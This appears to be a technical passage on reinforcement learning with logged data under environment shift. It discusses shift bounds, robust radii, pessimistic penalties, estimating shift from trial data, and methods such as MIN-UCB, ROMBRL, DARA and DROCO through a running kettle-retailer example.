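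The pricing example shows why a minimum helps. Suppose the company knew that the high price's profit was either unchanged in Singapore or different by at least 50 cents. The 240 visitors, too few to reveal a shift of 6.4 cents, would be enough to reveal one of 50 cents, which is nearly eight standard errors. The company could test the old data with only those 240 visitors and trust the data if they passed.

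The assumption is hard to justify for a new product, though, because it excludes small differences, and a new kettle will probably sell a little differently in every situation. It is more plausible when a change affects only a few parts of a system, as when one of a robot's motors is replaced.

### When actions have later consequences

Zhang and Sinclair extend these results from bandits to processes that follow the linear mixture model introduced earlier. In the kettle example, the learner must find the weights of quiet and busy weeks. It receives M logged trajectories from the old environment and a valid bound Δ on the shift, then runs K episodes in the new environment.

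Their Proposition 7 explains why they assume a known Δ. An algorithm that doesn't know Δ, and whose regret grows more slowly than √K whenever the environments match, must do badly in some shifted environment. The proposition's formula puts the regret there above order √K, which is the worst-case order for online-only learning. They describe the regret as only of order √K, which would hardly be a loss compared with online-only learning. They omit the proof and refer to Cheung and Lyu's example.

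A calculation with two arms supports the stronger version. Let r be the learner's largest regret, over all possible gaps, when the old data are accurate, and consider a gap of 1/(2r). In the aligned world, the learner can try the worse arm at most 2r² times on average. The steps of the pricing argument then give a regret of at least about

K/(22r) − r

in a misleading world where that arm is better by the same gap. With a million episodes and an r of 10, this is about 4,600. If r grows more slowly than √K, then K/r grows faster than √K, so the learner does worse than online-only learning. The result carries over to linear mixture processes because a bandit is a special case of one. Choosing an arm leads to a "win" state with a probability equal to the arm's mean reward, and otherwise to a "lose" state.

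When given Δ, Zhang and Sinclair's algorithm resembles MIN-UCB but uses the weights of the components instead of the means of the arms. It estimates these weights by predicting the value of the next state. Suppose a shelf holds ten kettles, the manager orders none, and having ten, five or no kettles next Monday is worth 10, 6 or 0. With the probabilities given earlier, a quiet week leads to an average value of 6.6 and a busy week to 3.4. The old kettle's weights of 0.75 and 0.25 therefore predict an average of 5.8, and the new kettle's weights of 0.25 and 0.75 predict 4.2. A regression finds the weights that best predict the observed values.

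In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the weights from the online records alone and draws a confidence region around the estimate.
2. It estimates them again from the old and new records together. It draws a second region, with extra room for a shift of Δ.
3. It keeps only the weights that lie in both regions and plans as if the most favourable of these were true.

If Δ is valid, both regions very likely contain the true weights. If the old data are poor or Δ is large, the second region is so big that it excludes nothing, and the algorithm relies on the first.

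Zhang and Sinclair measure coverage with a number τ, which reflects how much an average logged trajectory reveals about the combination of weights that the log covers worst. The algorithm doesn't need to be told τ, since it can compute what it needs from the log. The regret bound simplifies when the log is long, with τM well above K. Leaving out logarithms and the factors for the horizon and the number of weights, it is about

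min { K/√(τM) + ΔK/τ, √K }

The first term comes from sampling error in the log, and the second from the possible shift. The total is capped at √K, the regret of learning online from scratch. The following table gives the size of this expression for 10,000 episodes and 100 million logged trajectories. These values illustrate how the bound behaves and are not predictions of actual regret.

| Shift bound Δ | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
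|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100 |

A value of 100 means that the old data bring no guaranteed benefit. At a Δ of 0.0001, the log is valuable with the better coverage but has no guaranteed benefit with the poorer one. In general, ten times the coverage allows a shift bound about ten times as large. A retailer that expects its products to change could therefore make its log more useful later by having managers vary their orders more. But the shifts in the table are tiny. The two kettles' weights differ by 0.71, and this theory doesn't guarantee any benefit from old data at that distance.

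When the log has good coverage, about K² trajectories are enough, and more hardly help. With a log of that size, regret stays of order log K if Δ is about 1/K or less. Zhang and Sinclair's lower bound for well-covered logs nearly matches their upper bound, though the two depend differently on the horizon and the number of weights.

The √K cap on regret improves on a 2022 method by Chen and colleagues, which also took a shift bound as an input. That method's regret bound includes the term ΔK however large or small the shift is. With 10,000 episodes and a Δ of 0.1, that term alone is 1,000. Leaving out constants, this is ten times the regret of ignoring the logged data, which is √K, or 100.

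### What the log has to cover

Pessimistic offline methods need a log that covers one good policy. Zhang and Sinclair show that this is not enough when the environment shifts. In their example, the first two arms have the same means in both environments, 0.5 and 0.5 − 1/√K. The third arm's mean is slightly above 0.5 in the old environment and slightly below it in the new one. If the managers of the old system always chose the third arm, the log covers the old environment's best policy perfectly. But in the new environment the learner has to choose between the first two arms, and the log contains no data on either, so its regret is still of order √K.

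The learner also has to choose suitable values for the states when it fits the weights to the log. If it gives every state a value of 1, both components always predict 1, and the learner learns nothing about the weights, even from an infinite log. If it gives a value of 1 only to an empty shelf, the quiet-week component predicts 0.1 and the busy-week component predicts 0.5. Doing the same for a full shelf of ten gives 0.3 and 0.1. Those two regressions determine both weights. Zhang and Sinclair therefore choose the values that reveal the most about the weights, rather than pessimistic estimates of how good each state is.

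Logs from a learning algorithm often cover the arms unevenly, because the algorithm gradually stops choosing arms that perform badly. Zhang and Sinclair analyse a log that UCB produced in the old environment. This log can still be informative if the arms had similar values in that environment, since UCB then keeps choosing all of them for a long time.

### Why unknown drift and corruption are different

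Some online methods do adapt to an unknown amount of change. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) gives a general way to turn an algorithm for fixed environments into one for changing environments. The resulting algorithm has regret of the best possible order in most of the problems studied, and it doesn't need information about how often or how much the environment changes. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) considers an adversary who interferes during learning. Its algorithm doesn't need the total corruption as an input, and its regret is about that of ordinary online learning plus an amount proportional to that total.

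These results are consistent with Cheung and Lyu's theorem because they guarantee less. When there is no drift or corruption, both methods are designed to match the regret of an ordinary online learner. That regret already includes the losses from trying poor options, so the methods can keep checking for changes. Cheung and Lyu's learner is supposed to do better than an ordinary online learner when the old data are accurate, and it can only do so by skipping some of the checks.

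A learner also can't get around the theorem by treating an old log as the corrupted start of an online run. The learner didn't choose the actions in the log, so the online guarantees don't cover those records. Even if they did, the total corruption would grow with the length of the log. A shift of 0.05 per record adds up to 50 over 1,000 records and 50,000 over a million, so a longer log would make the guarantee worse.

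## What goes wrong when the assumed shift is too small or too large?

When a method takes a shift bound as an input, users will often get the bound wrong. A bound that is too large weakens the method's guarantees but leaves them true, while one that is too small can make them false. Either error can also harm the policy itself, because too much caution can reduce its reward as much as too little.

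### How a small change in the model affects a policy's value

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). Now change the transition model by a total variation distance of at most r at every pair of state and action. In a single step, the most harmful change moves a share r of the probability from the best next state to the worst. The values of those states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the average value of the next state falls by at most r/(1 − γ), and discounting multiplies this by γ. The same can happen at every later step, and the discount weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of any policy therefore changes by at most

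γ · r / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.9 and r at 0.01, this is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing.

The real change can be nearly that bad or much milder, depending on whether the system recovers. Suppose a shop earns 1 every week under the old model. In one new model, it closes for good with probability r each week. In another, it loses a single week's earnings with probability r each week, then carries on as before.

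| γ | r | Highest possible value | Upper limit on the loss | Loss if the shop may close for good | Loss if it may lose single weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 0.99 |

The harm from an error in the shift bound depends on how much worse the worst state is than the best. If D is that difference in value under the old model, the limit on the loss becomes γ · r · D/(1 − γ). For a retailer who can restock every Monday, D is probably a few weeks' profit, so a small error does little harm. For a robot that can't get up after a fall, D is close to the whole value of the policy.

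### Planning with the wrong radius

Suppose the actual shift has size b and the retailer plans with radius a. How much worse is the resulting policy than one planned with b, if we judge both by their worst case at radius b?

For every model in the larger of the two balls, the smaller ball contains a model at most |a − b| away, which we can find by moving the first model part of the way back towards the nominal one. So changing the radius from a to b changes any policy's worst-case value by at most

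γ · |a − b| / (1 − γ)²

If the assumed size a is smaller than the true size b, the chosen policy's worst case can drop by up to this amount when the ball grows to b. No other policy had a better worst case at size a, and none can gain from a larger ball, so the chosen policy ends up behind the best policy by at most this amount. If a is larger than b, shrinking the ball to b can't lower the chosen policy's worst case or raise any other policy's by more than this amount, so the same limit applies.

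The earlier choice between a safe and a risky action illustrates both errors. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky one gives 0.8 minus the shift.

| Radius used | Actual size of the shift | Action chosen | Value certified | Worst case at the actual size | Best achievable worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Risky | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

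Both learners lose 0.1. But the first learner's certificate is 0.6 when the action yields only 0.4, while the second's is valid but lower than it could have been. This difference matters if someone relies on the certificate, for example to decide whether to launch the product.

An error in the radius doesn't always change the policy. Every radius above 0.3 leads to the safe action here, so a user who sets the radius to 0.8 when the shift is 0.35 loses nothing. But a problem with many states can have many such thresholds, and they are hard to find without solving the problem at several radii.

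These limits compare worst cases, not the rewards that the retailer will actually earn. Even with the correct radius, the retailer doesn't know the direction of the shift. By a similar argument, the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the actual new environment by at most

γ · (b + max(a, b)) / (1 − γ)²

This bound is the same for every radius from 0 to b and rises beyond b. Using the correct radius gives the retailer a valid certificate, but the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one for the new kettle is the same as if the retailer had ignored the shift.

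### Penalties that are too small

The pessimism lemma requires every penalty to be at least as large as the error it is meant to cover. Suppose some penalties fall short by up to e. Repeating the lemma's proof with this shortfall gives

suboptimality ≤ 2 · E[ Σ γᵗ b(sₜ, aₜ) ] + 2e/(1 − γ)

where b(s, a) is again the penalty. With γ at 0.9, a shortfall of 0.1 adds 2 to the limit.

Half of the extra term comes from undervaluing the comparison policy and half from overvaluing the learned one. Overvaluing the learned policy is more troublesome. If the penalties are valid, the learner doesn't need good data about actions that the comparison policy never takes, but if they are too small, it can choose an action because its value is badly overestimated, even if no sensible policy would take that action.

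Understating the corruption level causes this problem. In the earlier two-armed example, the log had 100 rows for arm 1, all with a reward of 1, and 900 rows for arm 2, with an average reward of 0.5. Suppose the learner lowers each arm's average by the most that false rows could have added to it. If we ignore sampling error, its choice depends on the assumed number of false rows as follows.

| Assumed number of false rows | Lowest possible mean, arm 1 | Lowest possible mean, arm 2 | Choice |
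|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.49 | Arm 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Arm 1 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Arm 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.39 | Arm 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.28 | Arm 2 |

In the falsified world, all 100 of arm 1's rewards are false, and its true reward is 0. A learner that assumes 50 false rows certifies a value of 0.5 for arm 1, chooses it, and earns 0. A learner that assumes 60 also underestimates the number of false rows but still chooses the right arm. A learner that assumes 200 makes the same choice as one that assumes 100 but certifies a lower value.

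In the clean world, where arm 1's reward really is 1, the losses are reversed. Every learner that assumes more than 56 false rows chooses arm 2 and loses 0.5. Overstating the corruption level can therefore lose as much reward as understating it, and its only advantage is a safer certificate.

### A bias bound that hides the best arm

A learner using MIN-UCB may never detect that its shift bound is wrong, even if it keeps interacting with the environment. MIN-UCB uses the smaller of an online and a pooled upper limit for each arm.

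Suppose the better of two arms has an online mean of 0.6 but had a mean of 0.2 in the old data. The other arm's mean is 0.5 in both. Each arm has 10,000 old records, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A valid bias bound V for the better arm would be 0.4, but the user enters 0.1 for both arms.

After one online trial, the better arm's pooled index is about 0.2 + 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. With the settings in Cheung and Lyu's regret bound, this margin grows slowly and is still only about 0.09 after a million rounds, so the index stays below 0.4. The other arm's index is very unlikely to fall below 0.5, so the learner doesn't try the better arm again and loses 0.1 in every round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. With the same margins, UCB would try the worse arm several thousand times and lose less than 1,000.

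The learner sees no sign of its mistake because all its new records come from the other arm. A longer log of old records makes the mistake worse. If each arm had only 1,000 old records, the margin would be about three times as large, and the learner would typically return to the better arm after some tens of thousands of rounds. Each further trial of that arm would then tend to raise its index.

A bound V that is too small to be valid can still avoid lasting harm. With a very long log, the pooled index of the best arm settles below the arm's true mean by the amount V falls short of the smallest valid value. The learner keeps trying the arm if this shortfall is smaller than the gap to the second-best arm, but the user doesn't know that gap either. In the example, a V of 0.35 would be enough, although only 0.4 or more is valid.

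Setting V too large does less harm, because the learner stops using the old data. In Cheung and Lyu's simulations, MIN-UCB therefore matched UCB when V was large, even with 10,000 old records for each arm. In another test, adding old records helped considerably when V was 0.1 but made little difference when it was 0.3. When they compared bias bounds, they used only valid ones, so the comparison shows the effect of overstating the shift but not of understating it.

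Zhang and Sinclair report a similar pattern for their algorithm, which makes one estimate from the new data alone and another from the old and new data together. In simulations, it did significantly better than online-only learning when the shift was small and no worse when the shift was large. They also warn that combining old and new data without allowing for a shift can make regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Ignoring the shift amounts to setting the shift bound to zero, and regret grows the same way for the learner in the MIN-UCB example.

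Their algorithm, unlike MIN-UCB, sometimes gives a warning that the assumed bound is probably wrong. The two kettles' weights for quiet and busy weeks are about 0.71 apart, but suppose the retailer enters a bound of 0.3 and has a very long log. The region based on both kinds of data then stays near the old weights, while the region based on new data shrinks around the new ones. Once the two regions no longer overlap, the retailer can infer that the bound was probably wrong. This works because all orders share the same weights, so sales after any order provide information about them, whereas in the bandit example trials of one arm provide none about the other.

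### Why more conservatism is a poor substitute

A retailer who can't state a shift bound might instead make an ordinary offline method more cautious. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline method, lowers the estimated values of actions that appear more often under the learned policy than in the log. The user sets the strength of this penalty, and a stronger penalty brings the learned policy closer to the behaviour policy, which may be the wrong one to imitate after a shift.

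Suppose the log contains 90% risky actions and 10% safe ones, because the risky action used to give a reward of 0.8. With no penalty, the learner always chooses the risky action. As the penalty grows, the probability of that choice falls towards the 90% in the log, but never below it. After a shift of 0.5, the risky action gives a reward of only 0.3, so the policy's expected reward is between 0.30 and 0.32 however strong the penalty is. The safe action would have given 0.5, and a robust planner with any radius above 0.3 would have chosen it.

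Penalties based on row counts don't solve this problem either. The risky action has nine times as many rows as the safe one, so it gets a smaller penalty and looks even better by comparison.

If 90% of the logged choices had been safe, strong conservatism would have earned about 0.48 after the same shift. So conservatism can protect against a shift when the people who produced the log happened to choose actions that still work, but it doesn't identify which actions those are.

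Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report some contrary evidence in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies for simulated hopping, walking and running robots, then added random noise to the robots' movements, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state. The table below gives average scores over nine tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

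| Method | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |

CQL lost only about 4% of its score. EDAC, which penalises disagreement among neural networks, and RAMBO, which trains its policy against an adversarial model, both lost much more. CQL also came second to ROMBRL, Chen, Xu and colleagues' own robust method, in their tests on controlling the plasma in a simulated fusion device.

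This is consistent with the example of the safe and risky actions. Small random noise probably leaves most good actions good, so staying close to the logged data is a reasonable response. A shift that reverses the ranking of actions would be a harder test. The comparison is also imperfect because the older methods' noise-free scores came from a public repository, not from the training runs that produced their noisy scores. With noise, EDAC's scores on several tasks varied enormously between runs, so some of its apparent decline may be due to unstable training.

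### Five radii and three levels of noise

ROMBRL first fits a model to the log. It then trains the policy together with a second model, which changes to lower the policy's reward but must stay within a Kullback–Leibler radius ρ of the first model.

Chen, Xu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's suboptimality is at most

( √C / (1 − γ)² ) · √( 4ρ + sampling error )

where C is a coverage coefficient. The theorem assumes that the set contains the true model. If ρ is too small for that, there is no guarantee. If ρ is larger than necessary, the guarantee holds but is weaker. Quadrupling ρ doubles the limit when sampling error is negligible.

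They also derive values of ρ that are large enough to cover sampling error. As in other methods that compute a radius from the log, these values shrink as the log grows relative to the number of distinct state-action pairs in it, and they don't allow for a change of environment. That omission matters in their experiments, which tried radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 on hopper-medium-replay, a log from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They tested the policies with noise of 5%, 10% and 20% of each change in state.

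At 5% noise, a small radius was enough. At 20%, a radius of 1 was too small and the policy did worse, while radii of 20 or 50 restored its performance. The user couldn't have worked out which radius to choose by collecting more data from the noise-free robot. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that the radius should increase with the size of the disturbance, which requires some knowledge of the disturbance.

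They don't report any drawback to choosing too large a radius in this test, though there may be a small one elsewhere. Without noise, ROMBRL scored about three points lower than MOBILE, the best ordinary method, and they attribute this difference to planning for the worst case. But the two methods differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the radius.

All the other experiments used a radius of 10. With 10% noise, ROMBRL still scored 108.0 on the same hopping task, compared with 105.3 at 5% noise. One fixed radius therefore worked for both noise levels, so a user might not need to know the size of this kind of disturbance precisely. The results were more sensitive to some other settings. When the policy learned as fast as the adversarial model, the score on this task fell to about 3.

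The theorem can't explain this success. Even with perfect coverage and γ at 0.99, its bound is below the highest possible value only if ρ is less than about 0.000025, and a radius of 10 is about 400,000 times that.

A radius of 10 may still correspond to a modest physical change. ROMBRL's models predict each coordinate of the next state with a bell curve. If the mean of only one curve moves, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 10 means it moves about 4.5 standard deviations. When a robot's movements are nearly deterministic, the model can predict the next state precisely, so 4.5 standard deviations may be a very short distance. The same physical disturbance needs a larger radius when the fitted model is more precise, so users can't easily reuse a radius from one system on another.

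ROMBRL also limits the average divergence over the log, while many robust methods limit the divergence at every state-action pair. An average limit can hold even when a rarely visited part of the environment changes greatly. If the limit is 10, for example, a pair that makes up 1% of the log can have a divergence of 1,000 as long as the other pairs are unchanged. The learned policy may visit that pair far more often than the behaviour policy did, and the coverage coefficient in the theorem accounts for this.

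### Testing beyond the assumed range

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *RobustRLlib*. Their main test covered 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They trained each algorithm in the ordinary way for its type, usually with five random seeds, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 perturbations, grouped into four levels of severity. For the hopping, walking and running robots, the levels correspond to changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in gravity, body shape or motor strength.

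The robust methods averaged higher scores than the standard ones at every level of shift, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the harshest. Both groups scored lower as the shifts grew.

A policy can remain useful even when the shift is well outside the range assumed in training. Domain randomization, one of the robust methods, trains a policy in simulators whose physical properties vary at random within a stated range. For the three robots, Chen, Hu and colleagues varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by at most 10% during training, then tested changes of up to 40%. Methods that train in altered environments, such as the domain-randomized version of the standard SAC algorithm, still did best among the online methods under changes in dynamics. Any guarantee, however, would cover only changes of up to 10%.

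This qualifies the theory but doesn't contradict it, because the sensitivity bound limits the largest possible loss, and the loss in a particular environment can be much smaller. Training for a 10% change may also teach a robot skills, such as keeping its balance, that help with a 40% change. The worst-case theorems don't capture this effect.

The overall lead exaggerates how much robust methods gain when they learn only from a log. Chen, Hu and colleagues also compared each robust method with the standard algorithm it was based on. Online methods often performed much better than their base algorithms, but most offline methods performed about the same. The researchers suggest this is because a fixed log may contain little data relevant to the tested shifts, and because the conservative updates that offline methods use to avoid overestimation may limit how much robustness they can gain.

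Some robust offline methods may also assume shifts that are too large. Chen, Hu and colleagues ran robust fitted Q-iteration with total variation radii of 0.3 and 0.5 and a γ of 0.99. In an environment where a fall is permanent, a radius of 0.3 allows a worst-case model in which the robot has a 30% chance of falling at every step. A policy that would otherwise be worth 100 is then worth about 3, so good and bad policies are hard to tell apart. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' separate tests with noise, the same method had the lowest average score among nine methods. An oversized radius could explain such results, but the method also needs better coverage than most logs provide, and neither set of tests separates the two causes.

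The kind of shift matters as well as its size. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that methods didn't reliably do best under the kind of shift they were designed for. In tests that changed one part of the system at a time, the domain-randomized version of SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while a method trained against false observations did best under both false observations and altered actions.

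They also applied several shifts at once to a hopping robot and to a robot arm that pushes an object. The hopping test combined altered friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions. Even the strongest offline and online robust methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. For the hopping robot, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction can cause a fall. A user who accurately bounded changes in mass and friction but not delays would still be unprepared for this drop.

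A single score can leave out some failures. In another test, robot arms had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the ranges used in training, including unusual friction and longer delays. Domain randomization, which was not trained to limit strain on the arm's joints, succeeded in 99.6% of attempts but exceeded the allowed strain every time. SPiDR, which was trained to limit strain, matched that success rate and stayed within the limit in 84% of attempts.

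## Can the size be estimated from extra data?

A retailer could measure the shift to avoid the losses from setting a wrong bound on it. The old kettle's log can't help, because it would be the same however the new kettle sold. The retailer might instead use a small sample from the new environment, such as a trial of the new kettle in a few shops, or a record of how much earlier products differed from the old kettle.

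### A hundred trial weeks

Suppose that in 90% of the weeks with a certain order, some of the old kettles were still on the shelf the next Monday. The log is long enough that this figure has hardly any sampling error. In a trial of the new kettle, some stock is left in 80 of 100 such weeks. The only two outcomes are some stock left or none, so the total variation distance is the difference between the old and new kettles' probabilities of having stock left. The estimated shift is therefore 0.10.

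That estimate isn't a valid bound yet, since the true shift is about as likely to be above it as below. The standard error of the new frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04, which makes the 95% margin about 0.08. The true shift therefore probably lies between 0.02 and 0.18, and the retailer should use 0.18 as the bound. If the new kettle kept leaving stock in 80% of weeks, a longer trial would give a tighter bound.

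| Trial weeks | Estimated shift | Margin | Usable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.108 |

These figures are for one order size at one stock level. With 100 pairs of state and action, 100 trials of each would take ten shops about nineteen years. To be 95% sure that all 100 bounds hold at once, the retailer would also have to widen the margin from 0.08 to about 0.13. Distinguishing twenty stock levels rather than two outcomes takes even more data, as the earlier count-based formula showed.

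Without further assumptions, a finite trial of the new kettle can give a useful bound on the size of the shift in total variation but not in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The trial can't rule out a tiny chance that the new kettle leads to a state the old one never reached, and any such chance makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite.

### What the trial leaves out

If no shop in the trial orders forty kettles, the distance for that order could be anything from 0 to 1. The size of a shift usually means the largest distance over all pairs, so one missing pair leaves the retailer with the trivial bound of 1.

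A better estimator doesn't fill this gap. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee, 2026) estimates transition probabilities from logs whose conditions change over time. Its main guarantee needs very few assumptions about how the log was produced, but it covers the error only at the states, actions and contexts in the log.

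For pairs the trial covers, the bound adds little. The 100 trial weeks alone show that the new kettle leaves stock with a probability between about 0.72 and 0.88. If the retailer instead starts from the old kettle's 0.90 and allows a shift of 0.18, the range is 0.72 to 1. This second range contains the first, so it can't give a better worst case, and the retailer could get an equally good guarantee for this order without the old log. The second range contains the first at any sample size, because the bound is the estimated distance plus the margin.

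The bound is useful if it extends from orders the trial covers well to orders it doesn't. It does so in Zhang and Sinclair's linear mixture model, where all orders share the same weights. But the retailer has to assume that the new kettle fits such a model, and the trial can't test that assumption for orders nobody placed.

### Two ways to compute a bound

Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB algorithm needs a valid bias bound, and they cite three papers for ways to construct one. One of these, *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* by Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), deals only with sampling error. It sets the radius of a ball around the recorded data, measured in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

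As *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains, the ball only has to reach a distribution under which the true best parameters would be optimal, which need not be the true distribution. The smallest distance from the data to such a distribution varies from sample to sample, and the method sets the radius to the 95th percentile of that distance, or another percentile that the user prefers. If the parameter is a mean, any distribution with the true mean will do, so the radius is the ordinary margin of error. With a standard deviation of 1, that is about 0.2 for 100 records and 0.02 for 10,000. The radius shrinks towards zero as the log grows, regardless of what the new kettle is like.

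*Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention* (Chen, Shi and Pu, 2022), another of the three papers, does estimate an environment shift. It considers a hospital that must decide which discharged patients to follow up by text, phone or home visit to reduce readmissions. The hospital data covered about 20,000 patients, but only dozens in each class of similar patients. The learner therefore averages its estimates for the new patients with estimates from historical ones.

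The weight on the new patients rises with their number, n, and with a bound Δ on the difference between the two groups. The learner stops using the historical data for a given state, action and time step once

n ≥ log(2HSAT/δ) / (2Δ²)

where H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the logarithm is 16, this happens after 200 observations when Δ is 0.2 and after 800 when Δ is 0.1.

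The theory assumes that Δ is known. In practice, Chen, Shi and Pu set it to the observed difference between the old and new estimates, multiplied by a constant near one. They choose the constant by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held out from the fitting. In their hospital simulation, a fairly wide range of constants gave similar results, and the method performed better than the alternatives they tested.

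But good average performance doesn't make Δ a valid bound. In the kettle trial, a constant of one gives 0.10, where a valid bound might have to be 0.18. Small samples can cause larger errors. Suppose 20% of the historical patients in some class were readmitted, and the true rate at a new hospital is 30%. The chance that exactly five of the first 25 new patients are readmitted is about 10%. The observed difference would then be zero, and multiplying it by a constant would still give zero. With 10,000 historical patients, the learner would give the new ones a weight of only 0.25% and estimate the rate at 20%. Adding a margin would avoid this mistake, but it would also make the learner rely less on historical data early on, when that data is most useful.

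### DARA

Cross-domain offline methods combine a large log from a source environment with a small log from the target environment, where the policy will run. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed one such method, DARA, which changes the rewards in the source log so that the learner relies less on transitions that are rare in the target environment.

DARA trains two classifiers to tell which log a row came from. One uses the state, the action and the next state, and the other uses only the state and the action. Suppose the old log has 1,000 rows in which the shelf held ten kettles and the manager ordered none, and the new log has 100. With the probabilities from the earlier example, about 200 of the old rows and 40 of the new ones end with an empty shelf. The odds that a row with this ending came from the old log are 5 to 1. If the ending is ignored, the odds are 10 to 1 because the old log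 has more of these rows. DARA subtracts the logarithm of the second odds from the logarithm of the first. The result is the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one.

| | 10 left | 5 left | 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old kettle | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| New kettle | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

The learner multiplies this logarithm by η, a weight the user chooses, and subtracts the result from the reward in each old row. It then runs an ordinary offline method on both logs. The reward in an old row that ends with ten kettles falls by 0.51η because that outcome is less common with the new kettle, while the reward in one that ends with an empty shelf rises by 0.69η.

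The average of the corrections over the old rows is an estimate of the shift. In this example it is 0.10, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by the old probabilities. But DARA doesn't add a margin for the classifiers' errors, so the average isn't a bound on the shift. If the new log has no rows about forty-kettle orders, the classifiers still produce a correction for them, and the retailer can't check that correction.

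Liu and colleagues also analyse a version that fits transition models to both logs. They split the distance between the source model and the true target environment into two parts, much like the 0.10 and the 0.08 in the kettle trial. The first is the distance between the two fitted models, which DARA corrects for with its classifiers. The second is the error of the fitted target model. In the analysis they assume a known limit on this error, but in practice they replace the limit with a measure of the fitted models' uncertainty, multiplied by another constant that the user sets.

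DARA was tested on simulated robots whose body mass differed between the two logs. The following scores are for CQL, the conservative method discussed earlier, on two logs from a hopping robot. The first log comes from a moderately good policy, and the second was recorded while such a policy was being trained.

| Training data | Moderately good policy | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole target log | 58.0 | 48.6 |
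| A tenth of the target log | 43.0 | 9.6 |
| A tenth, plus the source log | 44.9 | 1.4 |
| The same, with DARA's correction | 59.3 | 3.7 |

In the first case, the correction made up for the missing nine-tenths of the target log. In the second, using the source log hurt performance even after the correction. A user with a valid bound on the shift could have foreseen such a case, but DARA doesn't provide one.

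### DROCO

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third environment, the one where the policy is deployed. This environment can differ from both the source and target environments, because a robot's parts may wear out after engineers collect the target log.

The method, DROCO, uses a robust cross-domain Bellman operator. For rows from the target log, the learner makes the ordinary update. For rows from the source log, it uses the lowest value among all states within a distance ε of the recorded next state. If the row ends with six kettles in stock and ε is 2, the learner uses the lowest value among stock levels from four to eight.

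The guarantee requires ε to be large enough that the region around every recorded next state in the source log includes all the states the same action could lead to in the target environment. The learner's estimate for a state-action pair in the source log then never exceeds that pair's value under the best policy that keeps to logged actions. If the regions are larger than necessary, the guarantee also covers some further change at deployment. Qiao and colleagues state the limit on that change as a Wasserstein distance. But a limit on the average distance still allows a small chance that the next state falls far outside the region, so the guarantee seems to need a limit on every possible outcome.

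In a random environment, ε has to cover ordinary variation as well as the shift, so even a retailer who knew the size of the shift would find ε awkward to set. A row in the old data may end with ten kettles left, while the same order of the new kettle may end with none left, so ε must be at least ten kettles. It would have to be that large even if the new kettle sold exactly like the old one, because the same order of the old kettle can also end with either ten or none left.

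The practical algorithm avoids ε. It fits several models to the target log, uses each one to predict a next state for every source row, and takes the lowest value among the predictions. This is again a correction and not a shift bound. Qiao and colleagues do limit the resulting overestimate, provided that the fitted models are within a total variation distance e of the target environment. With N models, the overestimate is at most

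1 − (1 − 2e)ᴺ

times the highest possible value. For five models and an e of 0.05, that is 41%. (The limit grows with the number of models, although another prediction can only lower the minimum, so it is probably loose.) The user would have to know e to apply this result, and they acknowledge that a small e is hard to achieve with little target data.

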